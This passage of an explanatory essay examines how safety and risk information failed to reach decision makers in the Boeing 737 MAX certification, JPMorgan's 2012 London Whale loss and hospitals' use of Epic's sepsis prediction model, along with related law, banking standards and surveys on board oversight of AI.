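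On the morning of 30 March 2016, Keith Leverkuhn, who ran the MAX programme, and Michael Teal, its chief project engineer, approved a redesign of MCAS. The new version could act at lower speeds and move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, up from 0.6 degrees. Boeing did not repeat its analysis of what would happen if a component failed.

About three hours after the approval, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737, Mark Forkner, asked an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The official, who had not heard of the redesign, agreed. The committee could not establish whether Forkner knew about the redesign. In a January 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted Forkner of fraud in March 2022.

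The Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in June 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the change, but key certification engineers and the staff who set pilot training requirements did not.

Teal did not know enough about the system to judge the redesign. He told the committee that when he approved it, he was unaware that MCAS relied on one sensor, that it could activate repeatedly, or that a test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond. He had relied on the engineers' advice. He was responsible for approving their key decisions but did not supervise them.

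Engineers raised the first two of these points around the same time:

- In December 2015 an authorized representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. The aircraft went into service with the single sensor.
- In June 2016, after a test flight, an adviser to the representatives asked what would happen if the sensor gave faulty data. A colleague replied, wrongly, that MCAS would shut down immediately.
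- The next day another engineer asked whether repeated activation was a safety issue. A colleague did not think so, except that a pilot could fight MCAS and over time end up with the stabiliser far out of position. That exception describes both crashes.

These were sensible questions, and the people who asked them got a confident answer. According to the committee, the FAA did not hear about the concerns raised in 2016.

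### The alert that did not work

The MAX was supposed to have a cockpit message, "AOA Disagree", that told pilots when the two angle-of-attack sensors gave conflicting readings. Boeing had told airlines that the message was standard on every aircraft, as on the previous 737 (Los Angeles Times, 2019). In August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, Boeing engineers reported that the message worked only on aircraft whose buyers had chosen an optional display. About 80% of operators had not chosen it, including the two airlines whose aircraft later crashed (Aviation Today, 2019). Boeing had tested the software in 2015 without noticing the fault.

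A review by Boeing specialists concluded that the missing alert did not affect safety and that the repair could wait for the next planned software update, which was due in 2020. According to Boeing's statement in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, "Senior company leadership was not involved in the review" and learned of the fault only after the Lion Air crash.

Several others could have reported the fault. An authorized representative knew of it and agreed to the delay. Staff prepared a notice for airlines but never sent it, and the company that supplied the software believed Boeing had informed its customers. Meanwhile, Boeing delivered about 200 aircraft on which the alert did not work. In August 2018, a year after the discovery, it gave Lion Air a manual that described the alert as working. The head of the Southwest pilots' union complained in Claims Journal (2019), "Until after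 Lion Air, our manuals said that worked."

Boeing told the FAA about the fault in November 2018. Axios' *Boeing knew of 737 MAX safety issues before fatal Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that an FAA official put the delay at 13 months, though it is closer to 15 when counted from the August 2017 report. All of the delay was notification lag. Boeing already knew about the fault, so better monitoring would not have shortened it.

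Boeing defended the low rating in *737 MAX Updates* (2019), explaining that pilots' procedures relied on other instruments and not on this alert. The FAA later judged the fault "low risk" too, according to PropertyCasualty360's *Boeing held off for months on disclosing fault alert on 737 MAX* (2019). But the FAA's acting head told Congress that once the alert was part of the approved design, it had to work on every MAX Boeing built.

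While the investigations were still under way, CBS News noted that nobody knew whether the missing alert had played a part in the crashes. Indonesia's final accident report, published in October 2019, lists it among the contributing factors in the Lion Air crash. Because the alert did not appear on the previous day's flight, the crew could not log it, and the mechanics did not have it to help them find the bad sensor. Boeing's reviewers seem to have asked how much the alert would help a pilot in an emergency. Perhaps it would have helped a pilot little, but it could have been the most useful entry in the log for a mechanic that night.

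### What the law expects a board to know

Boeing's directors did not learn any of these three facts before the first crash, and shareholders later sued them over this. Boeing is incorporated in Delaware, so that state's courts set the standard for its directors. In *Caremark* (1996), Delaware's Court of Chancery held that directors must make a good-faith effort to ensure that the company has a system for reporting important information to them. They can breach this duty by making no such effort, or by knowingly ignoring warnings from that system.

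For two decades such claims rarely succeeded. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a case about Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee for food safety, no regular time to discuss it and no rule requiring managers to report on it. Blue Bell pointed out that government inspectors visited its plants. Delaware's Supreme Court replied that complying with regulations did not show that the board itself had tried to monitor the company's most important risk.

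In September 2021 the Court of Chancery applied this reasoning to Boeing. It allowed all but one of the shareholders' claims against directors to proceed and dismissed their claims against the company's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. On the shareholders' account, which the judge had to accept at that stage, Boeing's board had no committee responsible for aircraft safety and did not discuss safety regularly, and managers did not have to report on it. They also said that managers gave the board only occasional, mostly favourable information, and that after the Lion Air crash the directors accepted managers' assurances that the aircraft was safe.

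The directors settled before trial, without admitting wrongdoing. Because shareholders bring such a case on the company's behalf, the directors' insurers paid the $237.5 million to Boeing. Boeing agreed to appoint another director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, keep the roles of chair and chief executive separate, and provide an ombudsperson for employees who do certification work for the FAA.

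The ombudsperson is probably the most useful of these changes for the cases above, because an authorized representative can now raise a concern without going through a manager. A safety committee alone might not have learned of the broken alert. By Boeing's account, even the senior managers had not heard of it, because the reviewers had rated it harmless. A committee that relies on those ratings learns only of problems the reviewers already consider serious. The committee would have needed something cruder to learn of the alert, such as a list of every approved feature known not to work on delivered aircraft, whatever its rating.

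Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021), in *Boeing*, place the ruling in a series of recent cases in which the court found that directors might be personally liable after a product-safety disaster. These claims are still hard to win. Sidley's *Delaware Chancery Court Affirms Importance of Director Oversight* repeats a well-known description of *Caremark* as "possibly the most difficult theory" in company law. Shareholders must show bad faith, so a board that set up a reporting system and ran it badly will usually escape liability. Shareholders must also describe the failure in detail before they can question witnesses, so in practice they work from minutes and board papers.

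*Marchand* also concerned a "mission critical" risk. Food safety is clearly mission critical for a company that makes only ice cream, as aircraft safety is for Boeing. Sidley notes that courts have since applied the principle to a drug company's regulatory compliance and a car-parts maker's financial reporting. A retailer's use of AI to screen job applicants would be a much less obvious case.

### Changes to certification law

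In September 2020 the House committee considered a reform bill based on its findings, which the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Opening Statements from Chairs DeFazio and Larsen During Full T&I Committee Markup* (2020) introduced as a bipartisan measure. Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act that December. Several of its provisions address the points at which facts about MCAS had stopped:

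- Manufacturers must give the FAA details of any system that can alter the flight path without a pilot's command, including how it can fail, and must report later changes to it. This covers a redesign like the one of March 2016.
- The FAA may not delegate approval of a critical design feature until it has itself reviewed the assumptions about how pilots will respond. An assumed reaction time of four seconds is exactly what its staff would now have to examine.
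- Supervisors at a manufacturer face penalties for putting pressure on authorized representatives.
- Large manufacturers must have a safety management system, a formal process for finding and tracking hazards that includes a confidential way for employees to report them.

Under the first provision, a manufacturer can no longer say that no rule required disclosure, but someone there still has to recognise what must be disclosed. The broken alert is a clearer example of the limits of legislation. The FAA's acting head said Boeing already had a duty to deliver aircraft with a working alert, but as of September 2020 the House committee knew of no action the FAA had taken against the company.

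New design rules also do little to improve factory records. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Workers had opened the panel for a repair, and nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place. The National Transportation Safety Board found that nobody had recorded that the panel had been opened, so nothing prompted an inspection.

### What boards hear about AI

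Most of the evidence on whether directors receive comparable facts about AI comes from surveys, many of them by companies that sell advice on the subject. The most recent is a September 2026 survey that IBM commissioned from the polling firm Censuswide, described by Market Business News. In March 2026, Walker and Fallon Smith, a company director and the founder of an AI business, collected several others for an accountants' magazine.

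| Survey | Interest of the organisation behind it | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM, 2026 | Sells AI technology and consulting | 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees, in six European countries, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates | 80% said an AI incident had reached the board or senior leadership in the past year |
| EY, 2025 | Sells auditing and consulting | Senior executives worldwide | 72% had scaled up AI, but only a third had governance protocols |
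| Gartner, 2025 | Sells research and advice to companies | Non-executive directors worldwide | 80% thought their board's practices inadequate for overseeing AI |
| Deloitte | Sells auditing and consulting | Board directors worldwide | 66% had limited or no knowledge of AI |
| Bank of England and Financial Conduct Authority, 2024 | UK regulators | UK financial firms | 75% used AI, and 46% only partly understood the systems they had |

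Four in five executives in IBM's survey had seen an incident reach the top, but this figure may overstate how well escalation works. The question combined boards with senior management, so the number of boards that heard about an incident could be much lower. IBM also defined incidents broadly, including data exposure, security breaches and bad decisions as well as failures of AI agents. Of the organisations where an incident had reached the top, 40% changed their AI policy as a result, or about a third of the whole sample. The other 60% may have fixed the problem another way.

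A more basic limitation of surveying executives is that they cannot report an incident they never heard of. If someone had asked Boeing's senior leaders in early 2018 whether they knew of a fault in the MAX's sensor alert, they would, by the company's account, have truthfully said no. To measure which incidents fail to reach senior leaders, a researcher would have to take a sample from the incident logs and trace how far up each one was reported. None of these surveys did that, and laws that require AI incident reports will not fill the gap if the reports go only to regulators.

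Three quarters of IBM's respondents think AI agents will have some power to make decisions by 2027, but only 37% said their governance was designed to grow with the number of agents. Walker and Fallon Smith suggest that directors ask how many decisions their AI systems make each day, how many of those a person reviews, and what happens when there are too many to review. They also suggest asking when the system's quality measures last showed a problem, and how the organisation found out. That last question is harder to answer with a reassuring summary, because the answer has to include a date and the person or check that caught the problem.

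## JPMorgan's 2012 trading loss and the banking rules on risk reports

In 2012 JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, lost at least $6.2 billion on a single portfolio of credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on how likely companies are to repay their debts. The portfolio belonged to the bank's Chief Investment Office, which invested deposits that the bank had not lent out. Newspapers called the affair the London Whale, other traders' nickname for a London trader whose positions were large enough to move the market. Unlike Boeing's directors, who had no regular reports on aircraft safety, JPMorgan's managers had daily figures on the portfolio's risk, and several of those figures pointed to trouble months before the bank announced the loss.

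JPMorgan's own management task force published its findings in January 2013. The US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations followed in March with *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades*, based on interviews, recorded phone calls and nearly 90,000 documents. The task force was not independent. Gandel (2013), in *JPMorgan’s London Whale review*, pointed out that its members said their view of the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, was consistent with his own conclusions about himself. The task force's account of the technical errors is easier to trust because it embarrassed the bank.

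### Value at risk

Value at risk, or VaR, is the loss that a bank expects to exceed on only a stated share of days. JPMorgan set the share at 5%, so a VaR of $100 million meant that the bank expected to lose more than $100 million on about one trading day in twenty. VaR does not measure how much more, so a portfolio that loses $110 million on its worst days can have the same VaR as one that loses $2 billion.

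Banks like VaR because it turns thousands of different positions into one dollar figure, which managers can compare across departments and cap. A model calculates it by measuring past price movements and estimating what similar movements would do to the present portfolio. If the model underestimates past movements, VaR will be too low.

In January 2012 the investment office exceeded its VaR limit of $95 million, and its positions pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million. Dimon and the chief risk officer agreed to raise the bank's limit temporarily to $140 million. Staff had told Dimon about the breach, but also that a new model would soon cut the investment office's VaR by about 44%. The explanation made the breach look like a fault in the old model that would disappear without the office selling any positions.

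The office began using the new model at the end of January, and its reported VaR fell by half, from $132 million to $66 million. According to the Senate subcommittee, the portfolio tripled over the first three months of the year, from $51 billion to $157 billion, measured by the face value of its contracts.

### The wrong divisor

Part of the fall came from a spreadsheet error. To measure how far a rate had moved, the model was supposed to divide the difference between the old and new rates by their average, but the spreadsheet divided it by their sum.

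| | Old rate | New rate | Difference | Divisor | Measured change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended formula | 100 | 110 | 10 | 105 (the average) | 9.5% |
| Formula in the spreadsheet | 100 | 110 | 10 | 210 (the sum) | 4.8% |

The sum of two numbers is always twice their average, so the formula halved every change it calculated. The error was hard to see because volatile days still looked more volatile than quiet ones, and a chart of the results would have had the right shape.

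The task force thought the mistake had probably halved the measured volatility (how much prices move), but it could not work out the effect on VaR. The mistake may not have affected every contract, and changes in how the model related one price to another would have offset some of the effect. The task force therefore did not attribute the whole fall to the mistake, even though both involved a factor of two.

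The investment office also wanted a new model because its staff thought the old one exaggerated the risk, so some of the reduction in the risk figure was intentional. Outdated prices may have lowered the figure further. When a contract had not traded for several days, staff often entered the same price for each day, and the model counted those days as having no price movement when there was only no new information.

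A simple way to check a VaR model is to count how often actual losses exceed its estimate. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve and a mistake halves the VaR, losses will exceed it on about one day in five instead of one in twenty. Over 20 trading days, that means about four such losses instead of one, enough to make a reviewer suspicious. The bank's model reviewers did only limited testing of this kind before approving the model. They did notice that staff copied data by hand between spreadsheets, and warned that this was error-prone. The office promised to automate the process but never finished.

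Even a thorough check would have depended on accurate daily loss figures. The Senate subcommittee found that traders had begun valuing their positions at the favourable end of the range of market prices, which made losses look smaller. On 10 April the office first estimated that day's loss at $6 million, then raised it to $400 million about 90 minutes later. Because a low VaR predicts small losses, the understated VaR and the understated losses helped to hide each other.

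On 13 April, the bank announced that the office's average VaR for the first quarter had been $67 million, without mentioning the change of model. On 10 May, after going back to the old model, it published a figure of $129 million. That December, its chief financial officer told regulators that the bank had not been required to disclose the January change before May, because it had reversed the change by the time it filed its quarterly report. Better Markets' *JPMorgan tells SEC new VaR model didn't require prior disclosure* quotes his letter, in which he called the new model an "interim change". But investors who compared the April figure with the previous quarter's were comparing results from different models.

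### Who saw the breaches

The investment office exceeded other limits besides VaR. The Senate subcommittee counted more than 330 breaches of the office's risk limits and advisory levels between January and April 2012. The table compares VaR with two other measures that gave warning.

| Measure | What it estimates | Result in early 2012 | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| VaR | A loss the bank expects to exceed on one day in twenty | Over the limit in January | A higher limit for the bank, then a new model |
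| Credit spread 01 | The change in the portfolio's value if the extra interest companies pay to borrow moves by a hundredth of a percentage point | Over the limit from January, and by more than 1,000% in mid-April | Risk staff called the measure outdated and discussed replacing it |
| Comprehensive risk measure | The loss over a year in extremely bad conditions | $6.3 billion in late February | A senior risk officer in the investment office said the numbers looked like "garbage" |

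The $6.3 billion is very close to the eventual loss, but this is partly luck, since the measure describes an extreme year and does not predict what will happen. Someone should still have asked why the number had risen so fast. Each of the three measures had known weaknesses, so it was reasonable to argue for discounting any one of them. But dismissing them one by one was a mistake, because they worked in different ways and all gave warning within about two months, leaving the new VaR as the only reassuring measure by February.

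Notices of the breaches went mainly to the investment office's managers and risk staff, who were badly placed to act on them. According to CFO, a magazine for finance executives, the task force found that the office's risk committee seldom met and that some risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge the traders. The office's chief risk officer, appointed in early 2012, was still learning the job while the traders built up the positions. News of the January VaR breach did reach Dimon in time, but it came with a reason to disregard it.

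The bank's main regulator, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), received regular risk reports that listed breaches and mentioned the new VaR model, but its examiners did not follow up. According to the Senate subcommittee, the bank left the portfolio's size and losses out of routine reports and answered requests with totals for the whole investment office, which managed about $350 billion. In late January the investment office told examiners that it planned to shrink the portfolio. Some of its monthly reports then stopped arriving, and the examiners did not notice.

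So the OCC had the warnings without the information it needed to interpret them. A breach in a $350 billion business might mean little, but a breach caused by one rapidly growing portfolio would have justified a visit. Yet on 13 April the chief financial officer told investors that the bank's normal reports gave its regulators full information on the positions.

According to an order by the SEC, the US securities regulator, the bank also declared in its quarterly report of 10 May that its disclosure controls were effective. The SEC found in 2013 that senior managers had known of serious problems with the portfolio's valuation and had not promptly told the board's audit committee. JPMorgan admitted the facts in the order and paid about $920 million to four regulators in the United States and Britain. Its directors had the kind of reporting system Delaware law expects, but managers did not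 use it in time.

### A standard for risk reports

In January 2013, just as JPMorgan's task force finished its work, the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision issued its principles for risk data aggregation and risk reporting. Bankers call them BCBS 239, after the document's number. The committee, where banking authorities from the main economies agree on common standards, wrote them in response to the 2008 financial crisis. When Lehman Brothers failed that year, many banks could not quickly add up how much it owed them across all their subsidiaries.

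Decision makers can also miss a critical fact because nobody has added up the details, which is the reverse of what went wrong in Robodebt, where officials relied on a total and lost the detail. Suppose three subsidiaries of a bank lend $400 million, $300 million and $300 million to the same company, under slightly different versions of its name, and the bank's directors have asked to be told of any exposure above $500 million. None of the three loans reaches the threshold, so unless someone adds them together, the directors won't learn that the bank has $1 billion at stake.

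The principles apply to global systemically important banks, those whose failure could damage the world's financial system. According to the Basel Committee's *Progress report on banks' implementation of the principles* (2017), banks that regulators had placed in this group in 2011 and 2012 had to comply fully by January 2016. Eleven principles concern the banks and three concern their supervisors. The main demands on the banks are these:

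| Subject | What the bank must do |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Automate most of the work, compare risk figures with other records such as the accounts, and control any spreadsheets that staff still use |
| Completeness | Cover all important risks in every part of the group, and identify and explain anything missing |
| Timeliness | Produce up-to-date figures quickly, and faster still in a crisis |
| Ad hoc requests | Answer questions nobody planned for, such as how much the bank has lent in a particular country as of a particular date |
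| Use by the board | Have directors decide what they need to know, tell managers when reports fall short, and learn what the reports cannot cover |

The rule on ad hoc requests is the most unusual of these. A fixed monthly report, like a commander's list of critical information, covers only the questions someone expected to matter. A bank that can answer an unexpected question within hours depends less on those guesses. The requirement to explain gaps is also useful because it stops readers from mistaking a missing figure for a zero.

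The principles would have helped less with JPMorgan's loss. Copying data by hand between spreadsheets clearly conflicts with the accuracy requirement, but an automated system would also have repeated the wrong formula. The more serious problem was that people received accurate warnings and found reasons to disregard them. BCBS 239 mainly addresses facts scattered across a bank's computers. It gives directors the right to ask for a better report, but they will only ask if they suspect they need one.

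### Ten years of missed deadlines

The banks have complied slowly. In a review of progress during 2014, 14 of the 31 participating banks said they would not fully comply by the deadline, up from 10 a year earlier, according to Markets Media's *Banks' Risk Management Seen as Lagging*. The first two results below are the banks' forecasts, and the later ones come from the Basel Committee's progress reports.

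| State of affairs | Result |
|---|---|
| 2013 | 10 banks expected to miss the 2016 deadline |
| 2014 | 14 of 31 banks expected to miss it |
| After the January 2016 deadline | 1 bank complied fully |
| End of 2018 | Every bank had more work to do |
| 2022 | 2 of 31 banks complied fully |

The Basel Committee called compliance after the deadline "unsatisfactory", according to A-Team Insight, a trade publication on financial data. The Basel Committee (2020) reported that no bank had fully complied by the end of 2018, so the one bank counted as compliant earlier had either fallen out of compliance or been found noncompliant on closer inspection. The result for 2022, reported in Regulation Tomorrow's *Basel Committee report on implementing principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023), came seven years after the original deadline. The Committee said that every bank, including the two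 that complied, needed more work to reach or maintain full compliance, according to The Asian Banker's *Basel Committee reports progress on risk data aggregation principles*.

The count of two fully compliant banks out of 31 doesn't show how close the others came, because a bank that meets ten of the eleven principles counts the same as one that meets none. If each bank had an 80% chance of meeting each principle, independently of the others, only about 8.6% would meet all eleven, or fewer than three banks in 31. Real banks' results are not independent, since a bank with poor computer systems will probably fail several principles together, so the calculation shows only that two out of 31 is compatible with fairly widespread progress. Readers need the results for each principle to know how much progress there has been.

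One reason for the delay is that many large banks grew by buying other banks and kept their computer systems, so the same customer may appear under a different name or number in each. Supervisors have also complained that boards gave the work too little priority. This is understandable, if unwise, because the expense is immediate and most of the benefit comes in a crisis that may be years away. Meanwhile, a bank can produce a respectable monthly report by having staff correct the figures by hand, and directors who see the report will not know how much correction it needed. Correcting figures by hand is too slow when directors need an answer the same afternoon.

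Basel Committee standards have no legal force, so national and European supervisors have to enforce them. The Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2020) describes a working group in which some of these supervisors exchange evidence and compare methods. Supervisors learn the most by testing a bank instead of asking how it is doing. For a review of 25 banks published in 2018, the European Central Bank (ECB) held "fire drills" in which banks had to produce particular figures at short notice. It also had them trace figures back to their source systems, which tests provenance directly.

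Enforcement has become stricter in places since the 2022 assessment. In May 2024 the ECB published a guide on what it expects from banks' risk data, starting with the board's responsibilities, and it made long-standing weaknesses in this area one of its supervisory priorities. In July 2024 US regulators fined Citigroup about $136 million for making too little progress on problems they had ordered it to fix in 2020, including poor data quality. The fine was small for a bank of that size, but it gave directors a reason to care about the data before the next crisis.

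### AI models in banks

BCBS 239 deals with the data in a risk report. A bank can have perfect data and still calculate the wrong result from it, as JPMorgan's spreadsheet did. Supervisors treat this problem as model risk. In the United States, the OCC and the Federal Reserve issued guidance on it in April 2011, nine months before JPMorgan changed its VaR model. They told banks to have each model tested by competent people who were independent of its developers and had enough influence to get it changed. JPMorgan's reviewers formally did such a test, but they accepted a promise of repairs instead of the repairs themselves, and an approval given on those terms may mean little.

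On 17 April 2026 the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation withdrew that guidance, along with three related documents listed in Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), and issued a shorter framework. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) still covers testing models before use, validating them independently and monitoring them afterwards. Banks are to adjust the effort to the size of the risk. The agencies expect the new guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

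Two of the changes affect what supervisors are likely to learn. First, the agencies state that the guidance is not enforceable and that they will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it. They can still act against unsafe banking practices under other laws, but an examiner who finds an untested model now has to show more than a departure from the guidance. Second, the agencies have narrowed the definition of a model to complex methods that use statistical, economic or financial theory. JPMorgan's VaR model would meet this definition, even though its fault was in one line of arithmetic. A spreadsheet that only adds up loans would not, and neither would a fixed rule such as Robodebt's averaging, although both can be wrong on a very large scale.

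The agencies also left generative AI, which produces text or other content, and AI agents out of the guidance, calling them new and fast-changing. Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* (2026) notes that other AI models remain covered. The guidance therefore applies to a machine-learning model that predicts which borrowers will default, but not to a language model that summarises those predictions for the board. Waiting is defensible because methods for checking a numerical forecast do not transfer easily to a written summary, but banks are adopting the technology in the meantime. In April the agencies promised to ask banks and others for information on AI "in the near future", as a step towards possible further measures.

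European supervisors have addressed AI through their existing rules on models. In July 2025 the ECB added a section on machine learning to its guide to the internal models that banks use to calculate how much capital they need. A bank must be able to explain a machine-learning model's results and justify its extra complexity. Since May 2024, Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has applied model-risk principles that cover AI to banks with approved internal models.

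The ECB's section would not apply to a language model that writes the board's risk summary, because the model doesn't calculate capital requirements. BCBS 239 would still apply if the bank is large enough to fall under it, because the summary is part of a risk report and has to be accurate however the bank produces it. A supervisor could check the summary's accuracy by picking a sentence and asking the bank to trace it to the underlying figures, as the ECB did with numbers in its fire drills.

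## Hospital prediction tools: who knows how well they work

JPMorgan had staff whose job was to test its risk model, though they tested it badly. Many US hospitals rely on prediction software that nobody has tested on their own patients. The software uses a patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of problems such as a serious infection or a return to hospital soon after discharge.

The best-known example predicts sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs and is a leading cause of death in American hospitals. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* cites research linking each hour of delay in treatment to a 4% increase in mortality. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals installed it. The model calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes,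 and the software alerts staff when a patient's score reaches a threshold the hospital has chosen.

### The 2021 validation

An external validation tests a model on patients its developer did not use to build it. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested a sepsis model on past records from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They compared the model's scores with whether each patient developed sepsis, which they identified using federal surveillance criteria or diagnostic codes combined with signs of inflammation and organ damage.

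Their main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. At Michigan the AUC was 0.63. Epic's internal documents and other reports had put it between 0.76 and 0.83, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*.

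A nurse cannot tell from an AUC how many alerts to expect or how many cases the model will miss. At Michigan's threshold, a score of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays and missed 67% of the sepsis cases. For 1,000 stays, 70 of them with sepsis, that works out roughly as follows:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 23 | 157 | 180 |
| Not flagged | 47 | 773 | 820 |
| Total | 70 | 930 | 1,000 |

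About one in eight flagged patients has sepsis. The lack of a flag is not very reassuring either, because 5.7% of unflagged patients have sepsis, compared with 7% of all patients. A manager could still make these results look respectable by reporting that the model classifies 80% of patients correctly (796 in 1,000), even though software that never flagged anyone would classify 93% correctly (930 in 1,000).

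Most of the correct flags also gave doctors no new information, because those patients were already getting antibiotics in good time. Of the 2,552 sepsis cases at Michigan, only 183 (about 7%) were both flagged by the model and treated late. At that rate, staff in the example would have to look into 180 flags to find five patients they might otherwise have treated late.

Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* reported that Epic disputed the study. Part of the disagreement was about what counts as sepsis. In University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but relied only on billing codes, which he considered imprecise. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis but not when it began, which is essential for judging an early warning.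 So both AUCs may be correct, but a hospital that saw only Epic's figure would not know what Epic had counted as sepsis.

Michigan had the data to find this out by late 2019. The study came out in June 2021, roughly three years after Epic released the model. Other hospitals had to learn of the findings from a medical journal.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in November 2022. The first was a formula with the same coefficients at every hospital. The second combines many small decision trees, and Epic lets each hospital adjust it using records of its own past patients. Epic also trained it on a clinical definition of sepsis that requires both a suspected infection and organ damage.

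Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the new version on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. The old version ran silently in the background, which let them compare the two on the same patients. The ranges below show the lowest and highest results among the four health systems.

| | First version | Second version |
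|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis, at a threshold that catches 60% of cases | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The second version did better on every measure at every site, but most of its alerts were still false. A hospital using it to catch sepsis within the next 12 hours would have to handle or silence 21 to 35 alerts for each case.

The 60% figure also leaves out some patients. Epic advises hospitals not to rely on scores from a patient's first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded anyone who developed sepsis in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of sepsis cases. If 59 patients in 1,000 have sepsis, the exclusion removes about 18, and the model catches 25 of the remaining 41, which is 60% of the cases counted but only 42% of all sepsis cases. Staff may not have needed software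 to notice how ill many of the excluded patients were. Still, a hospital director who is told the 60% figure should also be told about the 18 excluded patients.

According to Epic, 95 healthcare organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025. More than 100 organisations were still using the first, four years after the Michigan study. Some may have had good reasons, since switching takes work, but the published evidence had not been enough to make them change.

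### Why a hospital's leaders may not know

The company that sells a commercial model owns much of the evidence about it. The Michigan researchers warned that hospitals were relying on confidential performance documents that had not been peer reviewed (Physician's Weekly, 2021). Four years later, researchers still had to ask the company. In the 2026 study, Wong and colleagues give Epic's own AUC for the second version as 0.83 to 0.86, citing a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic. The figure turned out to be fair, but hospitals could not have known that from the figure alone.

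Even accurate results from other hospitals may not apply locally. Across nine hospitals and more than 800,000 patient encounters, the first version did worse where there were more sepsis cases, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses, according to University of Michigan IHPI's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. The right threshold also varies by hospital. In the 2026 study, a threshold of 14 caught 60% of cases at Michigan, and a threshold of 37 caught the same share at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan copied Emory's setting, staff might well be pleased to see fewer false alarms, but the model would miss more cases.

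A hospital that measures the model's performance itself will find that treatment has affected the data. The first version of the model used antibiotics as a predictor, so a patient's score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection and had prescribed them. Anyone who later compares scores with diagnoses may credit the model with detecting an infection that the doctor had already suspected.

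Treatment also affects which patients count as having sepsis. The 2026 study counted only patients whose doctors had taken samples to test for infection and given antibiotics, so a case that both the model and the staff overlooked did not count as missed. Suppose 100 patients have sepsis, doctors treat 90 of them, and the model flags 54 of those 90 and none of the other 10. The hospital's records will show that the model caught 60% of cases, when it actually caught 54%.

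An alert can distort the records in either direction. It may prompt a doctor to order the tests and drugs that later make the patient count as a sepsis case, or it may lead to early treatment that prevents organ damage and makes a correct alert look false. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is some evidence that its alerts were not creating many diagnoses.

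The most basic obstacle is that measuring the model's performance may be nobody's job. In the example of 1,000 stays, the alert log records the 180 flags but not the 47 missed cases. Nurses may know that most alerts are false, the IT department knows the threshold, and the staff who track infections know how many patients had sepsis. None of them knows what share of sepsis cases the model missed until someone combines their records.

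That check can be small. If a hospital has 70 reliably identified sepsis cases and the model caught 23, the true share it catches is probably between 22% and 44%. Even with a range that wide, the hospital's leaders can tell that the model misses more than half of cases. They can also run a new model for a few months without showing its scores to staff, to see how well it works before any alert influences treatment.

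### What hospitals report checking

In a study published in *Health Affairs* in January 2025, Paige Nong and four colleagues examined how many hospitals make such checks, using 2,425 hospitals' answers to a 2023 American Hospital Association survey. According to Healthcare Dive, 65% of hospitals used predictive models. Of those, 61% had tested accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients. So about 25 of every 100 hospitals used a model without having tested its accuracy locally.

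Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test their models if they had built them themselves, had higher profit margins or belonged to larger systems. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who can test one. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don't always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists reasons Nong's team suggested other hospitals might not test, including cost, a lack of technical skill, no financial reward and a belief that testing isn't required.

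More recently, the federal office for health information technology (then called ASTP, now ONC) reported that 71% of hospitals used predictive AI in 2024, up from 66% the year before (ASTP, 2025). Most of these hospitals had evaluated models for accuracy and bias and had monitored models after installation, but fewer had done so for all or most of their models. A hospital that tested its billing model but not its sepsis model could truthfully say that it evaluates its models.

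Three quarters of hospitals told ASTP that more than one group was accountable for these evaluations. That could mean that doctors and technical staff check each other's work, or that each group assumes the other has done the evaluation. Surveys like these also count how many hospitals ran a test but don't collect the results, so a hospital that found an AUC of 0.63 and changed nothing is counted the same as one that found 0.9.

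### The source-attribute rule

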